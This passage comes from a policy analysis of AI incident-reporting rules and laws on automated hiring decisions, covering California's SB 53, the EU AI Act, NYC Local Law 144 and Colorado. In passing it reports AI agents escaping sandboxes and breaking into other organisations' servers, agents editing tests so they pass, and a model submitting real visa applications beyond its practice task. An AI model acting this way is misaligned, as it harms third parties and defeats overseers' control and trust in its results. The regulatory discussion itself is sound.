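The main advantage is that the developer would no longer have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. An engineer can establish within days that an agent left its sandbox and logged in to another company's server, and an investigator can later check this in the logs. By contrast, nobody can check whether a developer honestly believed that an escape had not materially increased the risk of 50 deaths.

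Some of the triggers are less objective than they look. Agents routinely find shortcuts, such as editing a test so that it passes or calling a tool they weren't supposed to use. Each of these might circumvent a control, so LawAI's proposal would need to specify which controls count. The meaning of "cyberattack" is also open to dispute, as the argument over RubyGems shows.

A case at Anthropic is a useful test because it involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

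| Incident | SB 53 now | EU, on the Commission's reading | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Reportable if the Act covers the models | Reportable |
| RubyGems | Probably not reportable | Depends on the disputed facts and on "serious" | Reportable if the agents attacked the registry or evaded controls |
| German wiki | Probably not reportable | No clear category | Reportable if the agents evaded controls |
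| Visa forms | Not reportable | Not reportable | Possibly, as a near miss |

For cases like the visa forms, LawAI would add a duty to report near misses and anything else the developer thinks matters to public safety, public health or national security. It argues, correctly, that this creates no legal uncertainty because the duty depends on the developer's own opinion. But that also makes the duty hard to enforce against a company that always finds its own mistakes unimportant, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on the observable triggers.

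LawAI would also let Cal OES add categories by regulation, and would apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them. This matters because OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents on the German wiki. At present a developer's report need only include the date, a brief description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony after a report, and wants developers to have to preserve the evidence for five years.

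*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, also recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Unlike LawAI's definition, it calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face breach, but the terms excluded the effectiveness of the company's response.

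### The risk of too many reports

The obvious objection to broad triggers is that they would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. Cal OES came close to this objection when it said that the law shouldn't cover every cybersecurity incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. It also says the state should receive enough information about serious incidents, so it doesn't treat the volume of reports as a reason to keep the present definition.

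American banks show how over-reporting can happen. They must report transactions they suspect of involving crime, and they can be fined heavily for missing one but face almost no penalty for reporting an innocent one. They file more than four million reports a year, and critics have long complained that the useful ones get lost. The cause is partly the vague word "suspect", which makes it safer to report whenever in doubt. An observable trigger removes some of that pressure, since a developer can tell when an event falls outside it. But it does not reduce the number of reports if the event is common, and agents may evade minor controls very often.

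Aviation handles a large volume of reports by separating reporting from punishment. American pilots and other aviation staff send NASA around 100,000 safety reports a year. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, and NASA's analysts remove names before sharing what they learn. GovAI recommends trying similar safe harbours for AI developers. LawAI suggests a weaker version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. A safe harbour makes sense for near misses, where the information matters more than the fine. It is harder to justify for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because the attacker would escape a penalty by reporting what the victim already knew.

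California could also limit the volume by sorting events by where they happen. An agent that edits a test inside its own sandbox could go into a quarterly summary, while one that reaches another organisation's computers without permission would need a report within days. All four incidents in the table would need the faster report, if submitting a public form counts as reaching someone else's computer. Even this rule would need a definition of "without permission", as the visa applications show.

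The White House's AI task force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports, and it has put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The announcement's term, "incident", is broader than "serious incident" or "critical safety incident", so until the process exists, a company that wants to comply has to decide for itself whether an agent's mistake with a web form counts.

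## "High-risk" and "substantially assist" in laws on automated decisions

Laws on automated decisions apply to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords that use software to judge people, usually bought from another company, whereas incident-reporting duties apply to a few large AI developers. New York City has enforced one such law on automated decisions, covering hiring tools, since July 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to measure how employers responded.

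### New York City's definition

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

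In the code that New York City publishes, a tool falls under the law only if its output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The City Council passed that wording in late 2021 without defining it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied a definition in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

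- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors, including human judgment.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight, experience 30% and an interview 40%. Most people would say that the score substantially assisted the decision, but the law does not apply. The result can also depend on how the employer divides its criteria. A score weighted at 40% is exempt if "the recruiter's judgment" counts for 60%, but it becomes the heaviest criterion if the employer splits that judgment into two criteria of 30% each. Many employers probably have no written weights.

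If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter has considered only the ranking for the other 950. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that screening counts as an employment decision, so the first test seems to apply. The employer could reply that the recruiter was free to open any file.

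### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first systematic check. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Their searches and a follow-up survey found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with a job open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

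Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. That does not explain the missing audits, which employers have to publish.

The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no hiring software, or use it in a way that falls outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an unfavourable audit that they prefer to keep private. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they can count the employers that post audits but not the ones that break the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

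The 14 audits are weak evidence of how many employers complied with the law. The compliance rate would be about half if one in ten of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, but about a tenth if half of them did. To tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, an outsider would have to know whether the employer uses a tool, what the tool produces and how much weight the hiring staff give it. The outsider might learn the first two from a software vendor's advertising, but only the employer knows the third, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to explain why.

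Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, emailed employers to ask about the law, and 23 of the 26 that replied said it did not apply to them. Some were no doubt right. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city to comply, which arguably counts as a success for the law. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool, so even a published audit does not prove that the law applies.

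Employers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. But a discrimination suit can cost more, and a published audit showing a disparity would be evidence in it. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a group's selection rate deserves a closer look if it is below 80% of the most selected group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that line. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them, so the published ratios probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. The study, based on 16 interviews, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

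### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department.

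The department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with posted audits. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement. The department's review could therefore find a flawed audit, but not an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt, because it covered only companies that had posted audits.

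The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it probably would have seen none even if non-compliance were common. Its guidance tells complainants to give the name and type of the tool, but candidates usually learn about a tool from the notice that a non-compliant employer hasn't sent. The department agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

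The department's reason was a lack of resources. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. *Null Compliance* adds that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement.

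New York City's experience suggests that defining a term may not be enough. The city's definition, set out in a binding regulation, is fairly precise, but it depends on facts inside each company, whereas an outsider can at least estimate how much compute went into a model. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it, and requiring employers to file audits in a common repository. Outsiders could then tell from the product whether the law covers it, but some employers would have to pay for an audit of a score they barely look at. The council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

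### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, it required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar opportunity. The Act defined a substantial factor as one that assists the decision and is capable of altering its outcome, so the 30% score that falls outside New York's law would have qualified.

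"Reasonable care" was harder to apply, since nobody could say in advance how much testing was enough. The Act removed much of this uncertainty by presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed listed steps, such as running a risk management programme and assessing each system's impact.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it while objecting to its "complex compliance regime" and set up a working group to revise it. The legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement.

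*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes the order and describes it as the court's acceptance of a joint motion by xAI and the state's attorney general. The difference matters because a judge normally grants a contested restraining order only after deciding that the challenger has a serious case, whereas here the state had agreed not to enforce the law. The order also covers any statute that replaced the 2024 Act, and lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's next motion, which was due by 11 June.

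### The replacement

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology to "materially influence" an important decision. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

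The new trigger is still open to interpretation. Software materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. This test is close to the "more than minimal" reading of "materially contribute" in California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law's scope significantly narrower, and the law's long list of excluded software supports that, but the law would still cover the 30% score.

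The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations and on consumers' rights. The Act allows but does not require him to clarify the line between material and trivial uses, although GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide, states that he must do so by the same date. His office's draft rules of 11 August include two possible standards for "materially influences", according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. One concerns when an output is more than a minimal factor, and the other concerns when the state should presume material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for 26 October, so companies will have about two months at most between the hearing and the date their duties begin.

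The presumption could reduce the problem that undermined New York's law. A rejected applicant in Colorado who receives no explanation can't tell whether the employer used no software, used it trivially or ignored the Act. If the state presumed influence whenever an employer had a candidate's score in front of it, the employer would have to show that the score made no real difference. The Act requires companies to keep records for three years, but a company that considers itself outside the Act would see no reason to keep them. The attorney general generally has to give a violator 60 days to fix the problem, so an honest mistake about coverage carries little risk until that requirement expires in 2030.

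### Why Colorado changed its law

Byte Back lists "compliance uncertainty" among the main criticisms of the 2024 Act, alongside its broad scope and its burden on business. The burden seems to have been a bigger reason for the change than the uncertainty. To reduce uncertainty, the legislature would probably have kept the duties and clarified the terms. Instead, it removed the impact assessments, which had made "reasonable care" predictable, and replaced one open trigger with another. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions extensive pushback from industry, and the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that his original law had been "pretty aggressive".

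Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the creation of the committee that recommended the changes to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own Act. The dates don't support the EU link, because Colorado enacted its replacement in the same month. Federal pressure is a more plausible influence, though a late one, because Polis had already objected to the law in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

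### "High-risk" in the AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III under eight areas. These uses include filtering job applications, judging whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, marking exams and deciding on public benefits.

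Article 6 adds an exception. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act lists four situations that qualify:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
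- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them. Nearly any tool that scores job candidates or borrowers does this. Most of the disputed tools therefore don't qualify for the exception, so "materially influencing" matters less in Europe than in Colorado.

The table applies the three laws to hiring software.

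| What the software does | New York City | Colorado from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a score that counts for 30%, less than the interview | Not covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Ranks 1,000 applicants, of whom a recruiter reads 50 | Probably covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Summarises CVs without scoring them | Not covered | Probably not covered | Open to dispute: preparatory work, unless the summary evaluates the person |
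| Checks that applicants have filled in every field | Not covered | Not covered | Not high-risk |

In Europe, whether a hiring tool counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider sells it, not on how much weight each employer gives it. Two employers that use the same product as intended therefore get the same classification, as *Null Compliance* recommended for New York. The provider still decides for itself whether the exception applies. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so outsiders could see who had claimed the exception. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, which would leave outsiders in Europe closer to the position of New York's job seekers.

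### Why the European duties moved

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moved the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

One explanation is that companies did not know what the law meant. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed the date. The European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards for meeting the Act's duties.

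The Commission's first proposal fits this explanation, since it would have started the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The rules for general-purpose models fit too. Their central term, "systemic risk", is at least as open to interpretation as "high-risk", but a code of practice was available and the Commission began enforcing the rules on schedule.

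The sequence of events fits less well. The Commission proposed the delay more than two months before its guidelines were due. It may have known that it would miss the date, but proposing a delay also gave it less reason to hurry. Parliament and the Council then replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the guidance is poor. Much of the missing material was about how to comply, not who has to. A bank that scores loan applicants, for example, has been able to find that use on the list of high-risk uses since 2024.

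The timing better supports the political explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesperson ruled one out. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and help European companies compete. The standards were already running late in July, so their lateness doesn't explain the change of mind. The American government had also been pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. Even the comparison with general-purpose models can be read politically, because those rules bind a small number of mostly foreign developers, while the high-risk duties would fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers.

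The missing guidance probably gave the Commission a respectable reason for a delay that companies wanted anyway, and it may explain why the delay covered these duties and not others. A firmer definition of "high-risk" in 2024 would have weakened the case for postponement, but companies would still have pushed for it.

National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, posed another problem that guidelines could not have solved. In August 2026 the European Commission was still reminding member states to designate these authorities properly and give them adequate resources.

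## Enforcement and lawsuits before the terms are settled

New York City defined the open term in its hiring law by regulation before enforcing the law. Authorities dealing with the most capable AI models have often acted before defining their terms. In enforcement improvisation, an authority acts against a company under an open term without first publishing its interpretation, so the action becomes the only guide to what the term means.

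Enforcement that applies published guidance can look much the same from outside as enforcement without it, but other companies can compare the action with the guidance. Judge Collyer was able to overturn MetLife's designation because the FSOC had published its method in 2012 and then departed from it. Without that guidance, she would have had little to hold the council to except ten unweighted factors.

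In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may announce a new principle while deciding a single case, since it cannot foresee every problem. A reasoned decision against one company can guide a whole industry, but other companies learn almost nothing from a private letter or an unexplained settlement.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission had guidelines and a code of practice before its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes these powers as a sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel issues a warning, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in June, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*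 (2026). Article 93 lets the office require a provider to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

Article 101 also lets the Commission fine providers that ignore a request or refuse access, up to a single maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million, which appears to be a misreading. Those figures come from Article 99, which covers false information given to other authorities.

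The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. The Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and may require the provider to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. It doesn't have to open a formal proceeding before using its powers. It can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. A provider that receives preliminary findings before a fine has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the file.

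The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step it takes in an investigation restarts that period. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with similar rules for another group of the AI Office's cases, including ones about Google's and Meta's AI. Six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. A provider that misreads "serious incident" in 2026 might therefore not learn of its mistake until the 2030s.

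The office is small for this work. Before the powers began, Pisonero Hernández wrote in Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. Until it grows, the office will probably rely more on written questions than on its own evaluations, because providers do most of the work of answering them.

### The first information requests

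On 31 July, two days before it could compel answers, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act has no such category, and providers must supply what the Commission requests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

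Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but didn't name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, the questions covered:

- protection against theft of a model, whether by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what companies do about their safety recommendations;
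- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

Constantin adds that Virkkunen later mentioned the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests about the hacks to October, so they may have come in a later round. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

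By early December the Commission had opened no formal proceeding, though Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January.

### What a request tells everyone else

A company that received no request can learn the topics from Virkkunen's speeches, but it cannot learn the exact questions or which answers satisfied the office. The topics are largely unsurprising because the code of practice already covers security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

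Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no request might therefore be one the office knows well or one it has not yet noticed.

A firm such as Mätzler's, which acts for several providers, can see what the office asks and advise its other clients accordingly, while a small developer that relies on press reports cannot. The office could narrow this gap by publishing its standard questions, which would reveal no company's secrets. The American Securities and Exchange Commission goes further by publishing its staff's letters and the company's replies, with confidential passages removed, after the staff finish reviewing a company's filings. Lawyers study these letters to see how the staff interpret the rules.

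Even if the office published its questions, they would show only what interests it. A question about how a company protects its weights does not settle how much protection is adequate or whether the Act applies to the company's conduct. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies whether the Act applies as the unresolved issue for models that escape during testing, and the Commission may be asking partly to find out.

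A provider could test whether the Act covers its unreleased models by refusing to answer the Commission on the ground that it does not. If the Commission fined it for refusing, the provider could sue, and the EU courts would have to consider the research exemption without first deciding whether the provider had managed its risks properly. No company seems eager to become that test case, since answering costs less than going to court and a refusal would look bad after models had broken into other organisations.

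### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own wording

The first public dispute under California's SB 53 concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote itself. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. Chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

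The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. This would have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if strong hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

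Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

If Calvin is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework whether or not the model was autonomous, but if OpenAI is right, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found none, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would normally have to prove the violation, so on OpenAI's reading he would have to prove that the model had an ability nobody can measure definitively.

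SB 53 does not specify who decides what an unclear framework means. Under California contract law, an ambiguity that can't otherwise be resolved is read against the party that caused it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because OpenAI chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. If developers could pick whichever reading they later preferred, a vague framework would be safer to publish than a precise one. The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't help OpenAI here, because it protects a company against the charge of misleading the public, not the charge of failing to follow its framework.

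OpenAI's clarification also raises the question of whether it changed the framework or only explained it. A developer must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but has no such duty when it merely explains what its framework always meant. Anyone who thinks the old text was clear would see a new condition on when safeguards apply as a material change.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action on the allegation has come to light since, although Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. His office may also be investigating the Codex release, may have decided that OpenAI did nothing wrong, or may have had other priorities. Developers cannot tell which. The Federal Trade Commission sometimes publishes a letter when it closes an investigation without suing. If Bonta's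 office did the same, every developer in California would learn from a few sentences how it reads a framework.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports a stricter law. Clearer duties might suit the company better than a lawsuit over the current ones.

### Attorneys general using older laws

Officials elsewhere have relied on terms that courts already know. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and had disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker (2026)). Florida may struggle to prove these allegations, but it won't have to explain what "deceptive" means, because courts have applied the word in consumer cases for decades.

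On 4 August several states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. The copy on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a count of more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. Iowa has no law on frontier models, so its attorney general has no definition of a reportable incident to dispute. However, a general consumer law is a poor tool for this purpose because it can punish a company for what it told customers but doesn't require the company to tell the state that a model has escaped.

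### The federal orders of June 2026

The US federal government went furthest in acting without published terms. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

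*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That describes the effect well, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two products will hesitate to release a model against the government's wishes, whatever the framework is called. But a formal licence would also protect the applicant. A drug company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration knows what kind of evidence the agency wants and roughly when it will answer, and is entitled to reasons if it refuses. AI developers have no comparable published criteria, so they bear much of the burden of a licence without those protections.

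The Commerce Department can easily improvise export controls because Congress exempted them from the usual procedures. The department does not have to publish a draft and take comments, and companies cannot challenge its decisions under the statute ordinarily used to challenge agencies, although they can still raise constitutional claims. It can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. In August 2022 it told the chip maker Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell two of its most powerful chips to China.

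There are serious reasons to act this quickly. Nobody can fully undo a release, because people may already have used the model to find software flaws or plan an attack. A formal regulation can take years, and developers replace their best models faster than that. Explaining publicly what worried the government could also show attackers what the model can do. Some of this could have sounded hypothetical in June, but within weeks OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

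These reasons justify acting before explaining, but they are much weaker reasons for not explaining afterwards. In Nvidia's case, the Commerce Department published a general rule about six weeks after its letter, and other chip makers could then see which chips were covered. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November, four months after Anthropic's models returned to the market, that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for AI models. The government could at least have published the kinds of capability that concern it, without describing any particular weakness, and explained how a company can get a model restored.

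The EU's emergency power is slower to trigger but easier to contest. Before the Commission can block a model, it must make a preliminary finding that the provider broke the AI Act and adopt a formal decision, which the provider can challenge in court.

### Void for vagueness and fair notice

An American company facing an open term can make two related constitutional arguments, both based on the guarantee of due process. The first is that the law itself is void for vagueness. A law is void on this ground if it does not give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids, or if it is so open that officials can enforce it as they please.

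Courts apply this test less strictly to business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. One reason was that businesses can plan ahead and may be able to ask the authorities what a law means. That reason is weak for SB 53, because California's attorney general issues formal opinions to public officials, not to companies, and the Act creates no procedure for asking. But SB 53's penalties are civil, and courts are stricter when a law threatens criminal punishment or free speech.

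A defendant who raises a fair notice defence challenges only the penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its own rules on toxic waste but cancelled the company's $25,000 fine, because nothing the agency had published would have warned the company of that interpretation. *FCC v. Fox* (2012) applied the same principle to broadcasters. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity, then punished networks for programmes aired before the change. The Supreme Court set the sanctions aside without deciding whether the new policy was too vague.

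A successful vagueness challenge can leave regulators without a provision to enforce, whereas after a successful fair notice defence they can usually apply the same interpretation to future conduct. The fair notice defence therefore does more to discourage regulators from imposing penalties under a new interpretation than from adopting one.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and used terms that were too vague, such as "high-level summary" and "dataset".

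Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles denied the motion on 4 March. He first had to decide whether xAI could sue, since nobody had tried to enforce the law against it. He found a credible threat of enforcement because the state would not rule out acting against the company (PPC Land, 2026). This gives companies a way to go to court before they are penalized, but a judge in such a case decides whether the law is constitutional and interprets its terms only as far as that requires.

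On vagueness, the judge reasoned that the statute clarifies "high-level summary" by listing what the summary must contain (AI Law Wiki, *XAI v Bonta*). The list includes the datasets' sources, owners and approximate size, and whether they contain personal data or copyrighted material (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become The Regulator*, 2026). The judge also noted that xAI had used the disputed terms throughout its own court papers (AI CERTs).

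The list is a good answer to xAI's vagueness claim, which challenged the whole law. The point about xAI's papers is weaker, because a company can use the word "dataset" correctly without knowing how the law applies to hard cases. For example, a developer that merges a web crawl with 400 licensed newspaper archives could describe the result as one dataset or as 401, and the two descriptions would give the public very different amounts of detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries, as Jones Walker points out, but that doesn't prove the state would accept them.

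The statute also has no enforcement provision. Jones Walker explains that the attorney general would have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, at his discretion. Private plaintiffs who have lost money can generally sue under that law too. A judge in one of those suits would probably decide how much detail is enough.

The judge decided only that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, so AI Law Wiki overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, in a passage that MLex quotes, but he did not have enough information to call that likely. The order treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, according to the part reproduced by the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Governments have more freedom to require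 commercial speech than political speech.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has taken the free speech question to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other laws of this kind. SB 53's published frameworks would be an obvious target. If the company won on that ground, better definitions would not save the law, because the objection would be to compelled publication itself.

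### A vagueness challenge that succeeded

Eight days after Judge Bernal's order, another California technology law fared worse in the Ninth Circuit. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a trade association for internet companies challenged the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. The court kept in place an injunction against the Act's restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. It held that the restrictions did not make clear what conduct they prohibited. For example, they barred a company from using a child's data in ways it had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

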